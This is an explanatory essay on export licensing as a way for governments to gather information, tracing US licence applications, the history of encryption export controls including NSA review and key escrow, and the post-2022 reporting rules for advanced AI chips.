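# Export licensing as a surveillance tool: tracking who builds encryption, advanced chips, biotechnology and AI

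## What an export licence is and what it records

An export licence is a government's permission for a named exporter to send a controlled item to a named recipient for a stated use. Most industrial states require one for arms and for many dual-use items. These are goods, software and know-how with both civilian and military uses, such as machine tools, encryption software, advanced chips and laboratory fermenters. Each state publishes a control list of items whose export may need a licence. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, keeps the list for dual-use items and decides on applications under the Export Administration Regulations.

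To get a licence, an exporter has to tell the government who made the item, how well it performs, who is buying it and why. US officials receive tens of thousands of these applications a year. Together, the applications could show which firms and states are acquiring a technology, and a government worried about who is building advanced AI might reasonably want similar records. How much it would learn depends on what the applications contain and what officials do with them afterwards.

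Congress lists its reasons for controlling exports in Title 50 of the U.S. Code, *War and National Defense*. The first is to keep other countries from getting items that would add significantly to their military strength. Others are to slow the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, deny terrorists the means to carry out attacks, preserve the American military lead and honour international commitments. Congress acknowledges that controls generally work less well when one country applies them alone to items that buyers can easily find elsewhere.

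Exporting states coordinate which goods they control. The Wassenaar Arrangement, set up in 1996, is a voluntary group of some forty states that agree on common control lists for conventional arms and dual-use items. The Australia Group, which first met in 1985, does the same for materials and equipment useful in making chemical and biological weapons. Each member state still decides on licences under its own law.

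### One application, field by field

Corbel Instruments, an invented distributor in Ohio, has an order from Malaysia for forty pressure gauges that accurately measure near-vacuum. Chip factories use such gauges to control the gas in their processing chambers. Uranium enrichment plants use them too, so they have their own entry on the US control list (2B230) and Corbel needs a licence. Corbel fills in BIS's application form, which takes 29.7 minutes by the official estimate in *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), a rule on another matter. The application is free because Congress forbids a fee.

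| Field | Corbel's entry | What an official can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Control-list entry and model | 2B230, with the model number | Which controls apply, and why |
| Technical description | Range to 1.3 kilopascals, accuracy 0.2%, nickel-alloy sensing element | How capable the product is |
| Manufacturer | A small company in New Hampshire | Who makes it |
| Purchaser | A trading company in Kuala Lumpur | Who is paying |
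| Intermediate consignee | A warehouse firm in Singapore | The route |
| Ultimate consignee | An equipment builder in Penang | Who takes delivery |
| End user | A chip factory in Kulim | Who finally uses the gauges |
| Specific end use | Pressure control in twelve named deposition chambers | The purpose |
| Quantity and value | 40 at $1,900 each, $76,000 in all | The scale |

The instructions for the form, in *Supplement No. 1 to Part 748* of the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, require specific answers. Corbel has to give street addresses, because BIS does not accept post office boxes. It may not name a bank or a freight forwarder as the ultimate consignee. It must describe the end use more specifically than "research" or "manufacturing". The technical description has to cover every characteristic in the control-list entry, using the entry's own measurements. BIS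 requires more detail for some goods. Under *Supplement No. 2 to Part 748*, for example, an exporter of chemicals must also give the grade, the concentration and the registry number that identifies the substance.

A reader can also check the fields against one another. Someone who knows the equipment would see from the paperwork alone that forty gauges is a plausible order for twelve chambers and that four hundred is not.

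A reseller gives the manufacturer's name only "if known", so the record may not show who makes a product. There is also no field for the buyer's owners, which matters when a restricted company buys through a subsidiary. In September 2025 BIS issued a rule extending its restrictions to firms at least half owned by restricted parties, then suspended it. The suspension now runs to 10 January 2027.

Corbel's supplier in New Hampshire may already have dealt with BIS. A maker that is unsure which control-list entry covers its product can ask BIS to classify it, and must use the technical limits in its preferred entry to argue that the entry applies. BIS answers within 14 days. A classification request includes no purchaser, consignee, end use or quantity, because the maker doesn't need to have a sale planned. Officials can therefore use classification requests to find out who can make a product,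 but need licence applications to see the demand for it.

### Who reads it, and how long they take

BIS staff review each application first. *Part 750* of the BIS regulations gives them nine days from registration to check that the application is complete and confirm the item's classification. Within that time they must also approve the application, give notice that they intend to refuse it, return it because no licence is needed, or refer it to other departments. They consider the item, its end use, the reliability of every party and any available intelligence.

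Three departments have a standing right to see any application, though they can waive it for routine types. Defense concentrates on items under national security and regional stability controls, and on encryption. Energy looks for nuclear weapons uses. State has the widest brief, which takes in nuclear and missile proliferation, terrorism, crime control and sanctions. Corbel's gauges are on the list for nuclear reasons, so Energy's specialists matter most here, and the case might also go to an interagency group on nuclear exports that State chairs. (The Justice Department has an interest as well, in encryption and in equipment for secret interception.)

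If no one has dealt with the Penang builder before, BIS can ask for a pre-licence check. This is a type of end-use check, an official visit or inquiry to confirm the facts on the form. If the buyer or the host government blocks the check, officials weigh that in their decision.

Each department has 30 days to recommend approval, approval with conditions or refusal. The rules treat a department that sends no reasoned recommendation in that time as having no objection. Disagreements go to two interagency committees in turn, then to a review board under the Commerce Secretary and, as a last resort, to the President. The whole process is supposed to take no more than 90 days. *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, a survey from CSIS, a Washington think tank, traces this timetable to a 1995 executive order. The clock stops while officials wait for an answer from the applicant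 or, under certain conditions, for the result of a check.

Suppose nobody objects and BIS approves the sale, on condition that the gauges stay in Kulim. The licence covers only the item, uses and parties described in Corbel's application. If Corbel lied or hid a material fact, the licence is void from the day of issue.

In practice the process has slowed. The average processing time rose from 38 days in 2023 to 62 in 2025, according to a letter that the Senate Banking Committee (2026) published in July, which also cited reports of routine applications held well past the legal limit. Members of the Semiconductor Industry Association reported an average of 76 days for chip exports to allies such as Canada and Japan in the first half of 2025, according to Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department* (2026). Delays are usually criticised for their effect on trade,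 but they can also leave the government with outdated information, because a deal may change or collapse while its application is waiting.

### Four terms that stretch the rules

BIS's *Part 734* defines "export" to include more than physical shipments, and each extension of the definition means more activities may require a filing.

A re-export is a shipment of an item subject to US export rules from one foreign country to another. If the Penang builder sends spare gauges to Vietnam, it has re-exported them and may need US permission, even though no American is involved. If the Kulim factory passes its gauges to a different company across town, BIS treats the change of user as an in-country transfer.

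A deemed export is the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States. It counts as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence, even though nothing has left the United States. Letting someone look at the technology is enough, so if the New Hampshire company let a visiting Chinese engineer study its controlled production drawings, it would have exported them to China.

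The foreign direct product rule reaches furthest. It applies US controls to goods made in a foreign factory if the goods, or essential equipment in the factory, are the direct product of specified US technology or software. BIS has written several versions, each of which tests both the product and its destination or recipient. One version covers certain companies on the Entity List, BIS's list of foreign parties that exporters may not supply without a licence. It applies when such a company is the purchaser, intermediate consignee, ultimate consignee or end user, the same roles that appear on Corbel's form.

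For a foreign manufacturer, this means finding out which American tools its suppliers used. BIS offers a model certificate that a supplier can sign to give its customers this information. Firms that rely on a certificate have to keep it on file, so some of the records that licensing requires reach the government only if an investigator asks for them.

There are exclusions. Published technology and the results of open fundamental research generally fall outside the rules, and no one files anything about them.

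### Permission and information

An export licence determines whether a sale may go ahead, and the application leaves a record of the proposed sale even if the licence is refused. BIS processed nearly 38,000 applications in fiscal 2023 and approved 85% of them, according to Transport Topics.

Permission matters more than the approval rate suggests, because exporters do not apply for sales they expect BIS to refuse, and officials attach conditions to many of the sales they approve. Still, the lasting result of most applications is that the government knows about the deal.

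Governments can also collect information about exports without issuing a licence. A licence exception allows an export without an individual licence if the exporter meets certain conditions, and one common condition is filing a report. This approach is common in the encryption rules. A smaller example is the rule for foreign companies that mix controlled US technology into their own. Such a company may treat the result as outside US rules if the American share of its value is at most 25% for most destinations, or 10% for those under the tightest restrictions. It doesn't need a licence to do this, but it must first file a one-time report describing the technology, its market value and the basis for the valuation. The report's stated purpose is solely to let officials check the calculation, but it also gives the government a description of the foreign company's technology and a record that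 it contains US technology.

When the government drops a licence requirement, it can also lose the information that applications provide. Since October 2022 US companies have not needed a licence to release certain advanced computing and chipmaking technology to Chinese nationals who work for them in the United States, according to *BIS Can Better Minimize Risk of Unauthorized Releases to China*, the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's summary of an audit. Because the companies don't have to apply, BIS does not learn from applications which employees saw which technology. The agencies could have waived the licence and still required a short notification.

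If firms only had to report, I would expect their reports to be less informative than licence applications, other things being equal. Corbel fills in its form carefully because it wants a licence and would lose it by lying. A firm that only has to report gets nothing in return for candour. It can still be penalised for false statements, but only if someone discovers them. A designer who drops the permission requirement will need to give firms another reason to take care.

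### What would count as proof

Calling licensing a surveillance tool implies that officials collected the information, that intelligence or enforcement staff read it, and that reading it changed what they knew or did. Much of the evidence for the last two claims is secret, and people who write about export controls readily assume that information had an effect because officials collected it.

The rules set out what exporters must file, and official counts show that they file it. BIS reported that it processed about 30,500 applications in calendar 2025. Britain publishes its licensing decisions by quarter back to 2008, according to the UK government's *Strategic export controls commentary* (2026). An archived BIS page lists yearly analyses for 2014 to 2019, with deemed exports counted separately. These figures count decisions, so when officials process applications slowly, the total falls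 even as unread applications pile up. The figures also don't show whether the contents of the applications were true.

It is harder to show that agencies actually read licence applications. The U.S. Code requires the enforcement agencies to exchange whatever licensing information they need, and lets BIS share it case by case with agencies that have no enforcement role. It also names the Director of National Intelligence among the officials on whom the President is to rely in running the controls. These provisions show only that staff may look at the information. Part 750 describes a regular link with intelligence, in which BIS uses intelligence to judge applications, but it does not commit any intelligence agency to study them.

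The best public evidence comes from auditors, and it is discouraging. Congress wrote in 2018 that the system must allow "seamless access to and sharing of" export control information among the security agencies. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive for Congress, found in 2025 that the departments reviewing applications lacked ready access to all the information in them, because the information was spread across several classified and unclassified systems. Those departments have a formal say in each decision, so analysts further away are unlikely to have better access, unless they have a private arrangement that an unclassified audit would not mention.

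The Commerce Department's inspector general examined 76 of the 17,801 China licences that BIS approved between October 2017 and September 2022 and found none contrary to the rules, according to a summary by Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. Even if the auditors drew those 76 at random, the result is compatible with an error rate of nearly 4%, or close to 700 licences. The audit also covered only whether officials decided correctly on the papers in front of them, not whether applicants had been honest in them or whether anyone learned anything from them.

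The U.S. Congress' *Maintaining American Superiority by Improving Export Control Transparency Act* (2025) requires that two congressional committees receive a yearly list of applications to supply restricted companies in arms-embargoed countries. The list gives the applicant, item, end user, value and decision for each application, along with the results of end-use checks. The public may see only the totals, so legislators will be able to check claims that outside researchers have to take on trust.

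To show that filings have an effect, a source has to tie a particular filing to something officials then learned or did. Testimony rarely does this. In *FY27 BIS Budget*, Kessler (2026), the head of BIS, told a House committee on 14 July that the bureau was fulfilling its mission "more strongly than ever". Thirteen days later, the letter from the Senate side judged that the bureau's activities "appear to have ground to a halt". Both statements were made to argue a case. BIS's annual report has the same weakness, since it credits the controls with keeping sensitive items from parties of concern and was written by the agency that runs them.

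Court files are firmer evidence, because a prosecutor has to produce the document and a defendant can contest it. The 2027 BIS budget request includes 38 engineers who would make licence determinations and serve as technical witnesses in criminal cases, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Looks to Significantly Expand Enforcement in FY 2027*. But prosecutors often use a licence application to prove that the exporter lied, after a tip or a seizure has already raised suspicion. In such a case the filing helps convict someone but gives investigators little new information. A court file can show that a licence filing started an inquiry only if it records how the inquiry began, and prosecutors have good reasons to leave that out. Declassified records and the recollections of retired officials can fill the gap, but usually decades later and for cases that someone thought worth remembering.

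## Trading permission for information: the encryption rules

Encryption software scrambles data so that only someone with the right key, a string of bits, can read it. An eavesdropper without the key can try every possible one, but each extra bit doubles the work, so agencies that intercept foreign messages care a great deal about how long other people's keys are. The American agency that does this is the National Security Agency (NSA), part of the Defense Department, and it has also advised for decades on which American encryption products may be exported.

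The government could once refuse almost any encryption export. It has since given up most of that power, but it still requires many makers to describe their products and some to name their customers. The encryption rules are therefore a long-running test of whether a government can allow trade and still gather information from it.

### Encryption as a munition

Until 1996 the State Department licensed most encryption exports under its rules for weapons, with the NSA as technical adviser. A munitions licence had to name the product and the actual customer, as Diffie and Landau (2000) explain in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*. Software companies often could not comply, because they sold through resellers who did not know the final buyers or would not name them. The arrangement was attractive to an intelligence agency because applications showed how a product worked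 and who wanted it, and the NSA could advise the State Department to refuse a licence.

The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) concluded that the controls were meant to delay the spread of strong encryption and to let the government monitor and influence what companies developed. The council's committee had questioned officials, vendors and users about the system. Vendors had to register with the State Department even if they sold only in the United States, so officials knew who was in the business.

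The government loosened these rules in stages. From 1983 a single licence could cover sales to many users through one foreign distributor, who kept the records. In 1992 the NSA agreed to easier treatment for mass-market software that used either of two approved algorithms with 40-bit keys. A maker proved that its product qualified by encrypting a test message from the State Department and sending back the result. The product then moved to the Commerce Department's control list, where officials reviewed it once, generally required no further approvals, and afterward had little information about who bought it.

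A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values. In 1995 a French researcher found one in eight days with about 120 workstations and a few larger machines, and a student at MIT soon did the same with a single $83,000 computer. The committee could find no analytical basis for the 40-bit limit and attributed it to political compromise. According to Diffie and Landau, even weak encryption would have been a serious obstacle for the NSA if enough people had used it, because interception equipment has only a fraction of a second to decide whether a message is worth recording and cannot sort large numbers of encrypted messages that quickly.

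### How review changed the products

Officials could influence a product's design as well as review it. The NSA offered to discuss products with vendors from the early stages of design and to sign nondisclosure agreements. A company that accepted could learn what was likely to be approved and change its design accordingly. Its formal application then took only a few weeks.

Officials told the National Research Council that they approved nearly every export application, and quickly. Vendors replied that they had never applied for some products because they had learned in preliminary talks to expect a refusal, and that official processing times left out the time they spent negotiating changes. Both accounts can be true. Some of the most informative exchanges took place before vendors filed applications, so a count of filings from this period probably understates what the NSA learned.

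The export rules also affected American customers, who could legally use any encryption. Netscape's downloadable web browser had 40-bit keys, and far more Americans used it than the boxed version, which had much stronger encryption. Microsoft shipped Windows NT 4 worldwide with a 40-bit module that domestic users could replace, though the committee expected that many would not. One company removed all the cryptography from a product, including identity checks that the rules exempted. Another hesitated to build its software in separable modules because it feared officials would object to the internal connection where a customer might plug in stronger encryption.

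The bargaining could go as far as giving the NSA part of each encryption key, as Lotus did with Notes, a program that let office staff share documents and messages. The export edition of Notes had used 40-bit keys. In early 1996 Lotus announced a new one with 64-bit keys, which it could export because of this concession. The program encrypted 24 of the 64 bits with the NSA's public key and sent them along with the scrambled data. (Anyone can lock data with a public key, but only the holder of the matching private key can unlock it.) A thief or a foreign government that intercepted a message had to search all 64 bits. The NSA could recover 24 of them and search only the remaining 40, which is about 17 million times less work.

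Lotus did not hide the arrangement, but many customers had not heard of it. Swedish officials were surprised in 1997 when a newspaper there reported that the country's parliament and tax authority were using the export edition. The arrangement gave the NSA easier access to messages, which goes well beyond knowledge of a product. It also gave foreign buyers a reason to wonder what other American companies had conceded to get their products through review.

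It is unclear how often the NSA asked for such things. Zoe Lofgren, a member of Congress from Silicon Valley, wrote in 1999 that she had heard of private talks in which the agency urged companies to weaken their products in return for better export treatment. Her statement, included in the House Judiciary Committee's record of a hearing on a bill to relax the controls, *Security and Freedom Through Encryption (SAFE) Act* (2000), is secondhand and names no company. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 make her account somewhat more plausible. *Under the Radar* (Landau, 2014) quotes their description of an NSA project to covertly influence commercial designs and make the products exploitable. But the quoted passages don't mention export review, so any link between the two is an inference.

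### Asking for spare keys

The Clinton administration wanted a more general solution called key recovery, in which a third party would hold a spare copy of each encryption key and give it to police who had legal authority. In late 1996 the President moved control of commercial encryption exports from the State Department to the Commerce Department and gave the Justice Department a vote on export decisions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*, a briefing for Congress. Many in the industry expected little to change because State's licensing staff moved too.

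Companies could now export products of any strength if they built in key recovery. They could also export 56-bit products without it if they committed to developing a recovery system within two years. Commerce vetted the foreign firms that would hold the spare keys. It also asked for business plans, so for a short time companies were filing descriptions of products that did not yet exist.

The policy lasted about two years. Customers had already shown little interest in the Clipper chip, a similar government scheme for secure telephones. The FBI bought 9,000 Clipper telephones to start the market, and everyone else bought fewer than 8,000. Buyers had alternatives, since one security company had counted 1,181 encryption products worldwide by March 1996. In 1998 Commerce dropped the recovery condition for 56-bit products and let banks, insurers, health companies and online merchants in many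 countries buy stronger ones. That summer researchers broke a 56-bit key with a machine that cost less than $250,000.

Meanwhile, more than 200 House members had co-sponsored the bill that Lofgren supported. Landau argues that the NSA preferred new regulations, which the administration could draft carefully, to a blunt law from Congress. Stronger ciphers and fibre-optic cables were also making it harder for the agency to intercept messages, and it wanted money to break into foreign networks instead. Giving way on export controls helped it ask for that money.

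### The bargain of 2000

The administration announced the new policy in September 1999 and issued the rules in January 2000. The Department of Commerce's *2003 Foreign Policy Report* (2003) lists three principles behind the policy: officials would review products before sale, exporters would file simplified reports afterwards, and the government would keep its power to license sales of strong encryption to foreign governments, military organisations and countries of concern. Once a retail product had passed review, the maker could sell it at any key length to almost anyone outside the seven countries that the US government listed as supporters of terrorism.

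Industry had objected mainly to refusals and delays, and much less to the review itself. Even the House bill would have kept a single 15-day technical review. That made a bargain possible, because companies wanted access to markets and could tolerate a review to get it.

The government soon relaxed the rules further. In October 2000 it removed the distinction between government and private buyers in 23 countries, including the members of the European Union, and generally ended the 30-day wait for exports there. From June 2002 makers of mass-market products with keys longer than 64 bits had to submit them for a 30-day review by Commerce and the NSA, but for most destinations they no longer had to report their sales.

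By fiscal 2002, the Commerce Department's encryption controls had shifted from licensing towards technical review. The department received 915 review requests covering 1,538 items that year, up from 890 requests and 1,405 items the year before. It classed nearly three quarters of the items as retail, which freed them for sale to most buyers. It also processed 529 licence applications. It approved 391, worth $28.2 million, and returned 127 without a decision, many because the exporter had not needed a licence. It refused 11, together worth $210,214.

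Officials looked at more than a thousand products in a year and blocked about $200,000 of trade. Refusals had become rare, at least among the sales that companies proposed. Commerce also fined companies a total of $230,000 that year for encryption violations, so some exporters were not following the rules, but the total doesn't show how many.

### What officials said they learned

Barbara McNamara, the NSA's deputy director, made the most direct public claim about the intelligence value of review. She told the House Judiciary Committee hearing that it had given the agency "valuable insight into what is being exported, to whom, and for what purpose". She offered no example, and she was arguing against a bill that would have ended most encryption licensing. But she had no pressing need to invent the claim, because her main argument, that strong encryption would deprive the NSA of intercepts,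 did not depend on it.

Other officials seldom mentioned the filings. Best (1998), in *The Encryption Debate*, a paper for Congress on the intelligence side of the dispute, describes the NSA's warnings about lost intercepts but cites no official who said the agency had learned anything from applications. This is weak evidence against McNamara, because Best also notes that secrecy prevented a full public discussion. It does suggest that officials saw the controls mainly as a way to keep foreign messages readable.

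The National Research Council reported that reviewers of the filings examined export products thoroughly, and that American vendors were more likely than foreign ones to show them source code, the form of a program that programmers write and can read. Source code is much easier to study than the finished program alone. A code-breaker who had it could look for mistakes in the way a product made its keys, or learn to recognise its traffic. The Council established that the government had the information, but nobody has published an account of what analysts did with it, so whether the NSA's code-breakers used it in these ways is a matter of inference.

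The evidence of learning is better at Commerce, where officials used companies' filings to change the export rules. William Reinsch, the under secretary in charge of export controls, told the 1999 hearing that officials had learned from companies' key-recovery plans about several technical ways to give police access to data. They had also learned from individual licence applications that some products failed the rules' technical tests but still suited the policy's aims. Commerce then extended favourable treatment to "recoverable" products, such as systems in which a company's own network administrator can reach the unscrambled text.

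The NSA accepted the end of most licensing in 2000 but remained a recipient of the filings, as it is today. It would have had little reason to stay involved if it found them worthless. But officials also keep receiving paperwork out of habit, so this adds only modest support for McNamara.

### What companies file today

McNamara listed the product, the buyer and the purpose. Later rules have kept much of the information about products but dropped most of the information about buyers and purposes.

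The largest cut came in June 2010, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Encryption Export Controls* (2010) replaced the 30-day review and twice-yearly sales reports for less sensitive products with a company registration and an annual list of products the maker had classified itself. A company registered once, received a number and could begin exporting immediately. The bureau compared the result to a bulk licence because it now authorised companies instead of individual products. The bureau also expected applications to export encryption technology to fall by about 60%.

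BIS said the change would improve national security by focusing the controls and "streamlining the collection and analysis of information". The idea is sound, because reviewers with a thousand ordinary products to read have less time for an unusual one. But BIS no longer collected reports of who had bought the products it released. The change also makes later totals hard to compare with those of 2002, because one annual list can cover any number of products.

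The rules were cut back further in 2016 and 2021. Companies no longer have to register, and makers of most finished mass-market products no longer send an annual list. The current rules are in a licence exception called ENC, last amended in April 2024. Under ENC, no level of encryption is "unexportable", according to Bureau of Industry and Security guidance, but exports to some buyers and destinations still require a licence.

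| Product | Before export | After export |
|---|---|---|
| Finished mass-market product with standard encryption | Maker classifies it | No routine report |
| Other ordinary products, and mass-market components | Maker classifies them | Annual list, due 1 February |
| Specialist chips and programming toolkits; products with non-standard encryption | Classification request and technical questionnaire, then a wait of up to 30 days | No routine report |
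| Tools for network analysis and digital forensics | The same request and wait | Sales reports, due 1 August and 1 February |
| High-capacity network equipment, code-breaking tools, products customised for governments | The same request and wait, and a licence for many government buyers | Sales reports, due 1 August and 1 February |

Companies send their classification requests to BIS and their reports to both BIS and a coordinator at Fort Meade, who reviews all of them. An exporter can usually ship to customers in listed allied countries once it files the request. BIS can stop the 30-day clock if it needs more technical information. It can also ask questions long after the product has gone on sale, and may suspend a company's use of the exception if the company doesn't answer within 14 days.

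Suppose an American company makes a gateway that encrypts the traffic between a firm's offices at one gigabit per second, four times the threshold for high-capacity equipment. It files a classification request and answers the technical questionnaire. After 30 days it can sell to private firms in most countries, but it needs a licence to sell to the defence ministry of a country that isn't on the allied list. Twice a year it reports the name and address of each direct customer and the quantity sold. If it sells through a distributor, it reports the distributor, and names the end user only if it has collected that information. It doesn't have to report sales to Australia, Canada or Britain.

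If the same company also sells a consumer messaging app with standard encryption, the government probably won't hear about it. The company also doesn't have to file anything when it sends encryption products to its own subsidiaries abroad.

One requirement directly helps BIS track who is building encryption abroad. An exporter that has to file sales reports must identify foreign manufacturers outside the allied list that are putting its components, source code or toolkits into products for sale. It must also describe those products if it knows about them. BIS can therefore learn from an American supplier about a company it might otherwise never have heard of, though the quality of the information depends on how well the supplier knows its customer.

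The rules also build in reporting delays. A company that sells a gateway on 2 January need not report the sale until 1 August. A new product on the annual list can be on the market for 13 months before its maker reports it.

### Code that anyone can read

Philip Zimmermann, an American programmer, wrote PGP, a free email encryption program that used keys far longer than the export rules allowed. Someone else posted it to an internet discussion group, and in 1993 Zimmermann learned that he was the target of a criminal investigation. MIT Press then published the program's source code as a book, in a typeface that a computer could easily scan. The government did not challenge the book, and in January 1996 it closed the investigation without charges.

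By then the State Department had ruled that Philip Karn, an engineer, could export another book, Bruce Schneier's *Applied Cryptography*, which had source code printed in it, but not a disk containing the same code. The National Research Council saw some logic in this, because typing in the code takes effort and introduces errors. The committee also understood the government's worry about PGP, that a couple of copies abroad were harmless but 20 million might not be. Yet an export filing could not have shown how many people were using the program, since nobody who copied it from the internet had to tell its author, Phil Zimmermann, or anyone else.

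Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, raised a more basic objection. He had devised an encryption algorithm and wanted to publish it, release a program that used it and discuss both at open meetings. Under the export rules he needed a licence, because foreigners might read the code or attend the meetings. In February 1995 he sued, arguing that the licence requirement was a prior restraint, meaning a requirement to get the government's permission before speaking, which the First Amendment almost always forbids. The government responded, then and later, that software is a working tool and that the rules controlled it because of what it could do.

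In April 1996 a federal judge in California refused to dismiss Bernstein's case and held that source code counts as speech. In May 1999 an appeals court agreed that Commerce's rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint. Other judges disagreed, and the Congressional Research Service found that the outcome generally depended on whether a court saw code as expression or as a device. The Bernstein ruling did not stand as a precedent because the appeals court withdrew its opinion to rehear the case with more judges, and the government relaxed the rules before the rehearing. The Supreme Court never ruled on the question.

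Under the 2000 rules, an author could put encryption source code on the internet without a review, as long as they notified the government. Commerce received 242 such notices in fiscal 2002. Since 2021, BIS has asked for a notice only if the code uses non-standard cryptography.

For published code, a government can see everything about the product and nothing about its users. The NSA can download the program and study it like anyone else, so a technical questionnaire would add little. But there is no customer list, and even for products that normally require sales reports, BIS exempts free and anonymous downloads. Commerce admitted in its 2003 report that it was easier to enforce the rules on commercial encryption, where sales leave a trail, than on free distribution of open source. (Developers who publish the weights of AI models, the numbers a model learns in training, create the same gap.)

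### Before the sale, after it, or not at all

Prior review produces the most detailed information. Officials can ask questions while the company still has a reason to answer properly, and they see the product before copies spread. Seeing it early matters more for software than for pressure gauges, because anyone with one copy of a program can easily make more. Review works best when few companies make a product and its inner workings are secret.

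It is also the option most likely to change the behavior the government is trying to observe. The National Research Council found that small firms without export lawyers were the most likely to leave encryption out of their products, and that some foreign customers stopped approaching American vendors because they expected a long wait. A reviewer who can refuse a product can also demand changes to it, and Lotus Notes is an example of what those changes may be. If a government wants only the information, it should limit the reviewer's power to bargain. The 30-day rule does this in part, since the company may ship if BIS doesn't object in time. Publishing the reasons for every objection would also help.

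Reports after export make more sense when the buyer matters more than the design. They don't delay sales and give officials little leverage over the product, which is probably why industry accepted them. But the government gets its information months late, and only as much as the seller has. A software company that sells through distributors cannot report end users it has never identified. The rule therefore requires the end user's name only if the exporter already collects it. That keeps the burden low, but it also lets a company avoid naming its end users by not asking who they are.

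Sometimes the best choice is to require no filing. If officials can buy a product in a shop or download its source code, they can examine it without the maker's help, and nobody knows who all the users are. At most, the government should ask for a short email giving the code's location. Requiring an author to file and wait before publishing invites Bernstein's objection.

A strict rule can also reduce what a government learns. The National Research Council warned in 1996 that if controls drove customers to foreign vendors, American officials would know much less about the products in use, because foreign companies did not submit their designs to the U.S. government. A company that moves its development abroad to avoid a burdensome review also stops submitting new products for that review. Regulators who mainly want information therefore have a reason to keep the burden light.

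## Tracing goods to their users: the advanced chip rules

Unlike an encryption program, which anyone can copy, an advanced AI chip can only be made in a factory that costs tens of billions of dollars. Few companies design these chips and fewer still can make them, so a government has a reasonable chance of following them to their buyers. The United States has tried to do so since 2022. Its main aim is to keep the chips away from China's armed forces and AI laboratories, but most of the new restrictions also increase the number of filings officials receive.

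A typical chip passes through several companies. Nvidia or AMD designs it, a foundry (usually TSMC in Taiwan) makes it, and a packager joins it to its memory. A server maker or distributor sells it to a data centre, whose owner may use it or rent it out. The US government sees the early part of this chain fairly well but the end poorly, because remote customers use the chip without taking delivery of it.

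### The designer: one number for computing power

The controls began in October 2022, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2022) restricted exports of advanced chips, supercomputers and chipmaking equipment to China. The rule covered chips based on both their computing power and the speed of their links to other chips. Nvidia soon sold China the H800, a version of its H100 chip with slower links but the same computing power. A year later, in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), BIS dropped the link-speed criterion and adopted total processing performance (TPP) as a measure of computing power.

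A chip's total processing performance (TPP) is the number of operations it can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. BIS counts a multiplication followed by an addition, the step that neural networks repeat, as two operations. Nvidia rates the H100 at about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or roughly 15,800. The chip is twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, which gives almost the same TPP, so a designer gains nothing by quoting its speed at another precision. Under the 2023 rule, a data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more needs a licence for China. A separate test of computing power per square millimetre covers smaller chips that a buyer could wire together.

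Officials could read most of the designer's technical figures in a product brochure. The number is useful mainly because every later filing can refer to it.

### The foundry: who is ordering advanced chips

A foundry knows who ordered a chip and how many it made, but may not know who will end up with them. In 2024 TSMC stopped supplying a Chinese design company after a chip it had made for the company turned up in an AI processor from Huawei, which is on the Entity List.

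BIS responded in January 2025 with *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), which requires foundries and packagers to presume that any advanced logic chip is a controlled data-centre chip unless they can show that it isn't. An April notice from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) describes three ways to overcome the presumption. The chip's designer can be on BIS's approved list, the designer can meet the criteria for "authorized" status, or a BIS-approved packager can handle the chip. Under the 2025 rule, such a packager could clear a chip by confirming that it had fewer than 30 billion transistors, compared with 80 billion in an H100.

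The rule also requires foundries to vet newer customers and report more about them, and companies must apply to BIS to join the approved lists. These filings may be the most useful in the chain for a government tracking who is building AI hardware. A new chip designer needs a foundry long before it has anything to sell, so BIS can learn of it a year or more before the first licence application for its products. The designer does not have to be American or plan to sell to Americans.

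In November 2026 BIS removed some of these routes for designers that it had neither approved nor authorised. Which routes remain depends on where the designer or its ultimate parent is headquartered, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). BIS wants "critical oversight" of companies from certain countries that use advanced factories elsewhere. Its oversight does not cover factories that ignore American rules, so when a Chinese foundry makes an AI chip for Huawei, neither company files anything in Washington.

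### The seller: an application to send chips to China

Until January 2026 BIS presumed that it would refuse applications to send data-centre chips to China, so sellers had little reason to apply. It then moved to case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's H200 has the same TPP as the H100, and AMD's MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900, so officials appear to have set the limits to fit those two products. The rule (Federal Register, 2026) sets out what an applicant must supply to qualify.

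| The applicant must supply | What officials can learn |
|---|---|
| Number of units of the chip shipped to commercial customers for use in the United States | How much of this hardware American companies have |
| TPP, memory bandwidth and capacity, link bandwidth, peak power, and the reason for any change since launch | How capable the chip is, and whether the designer has altered it |
| Data showing that no American order will wait, and that foundry capacity for American users will not go to China | The state of supply |
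| Evidence that the total TPP sent to China and Macau is at most half the total shipped to American users of the same chip | The size of the Chinese market |
| Confirmation that no military, weapons or listed party will buy the chips or use them remotely | Who the seller believes the users are |
| The consignee's procedures for identifying its customers | Whether the data centre knows who its users are |
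| A list of intended remote users based in, or with a parent in, China, Macau, Russia, Belarus, Iran, North Korea, Cuba or Venezuela | Who will rent the chips |
| For chips that the consignee will rent out, a check that it won't pass on models trained on them to anyone the application doesn't name | Who may receive the results |
| A description of the site's physical security | How easily someone could remove the chips |
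| Name and address of an independent American laboratory that will test samples before export | Who can vouch for the specifications |

The chip rules also collect information about the domestic market. To sell H200s in China, Nvidia has to tell the government how many it has sold in the United States. Its total shipments to China, including past ones, can be at most half that number. The sales figure gives officials a good measure of one part of America's own computing capacity without any domestic reporting law.

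The Chinese data centre's customers are harder to identify, because the seller has to get their names from the data centre. The list covers *intended* users at the time of the application, and the rule does not routinely require updates, though BIS could add that requirement to the licence conditions.

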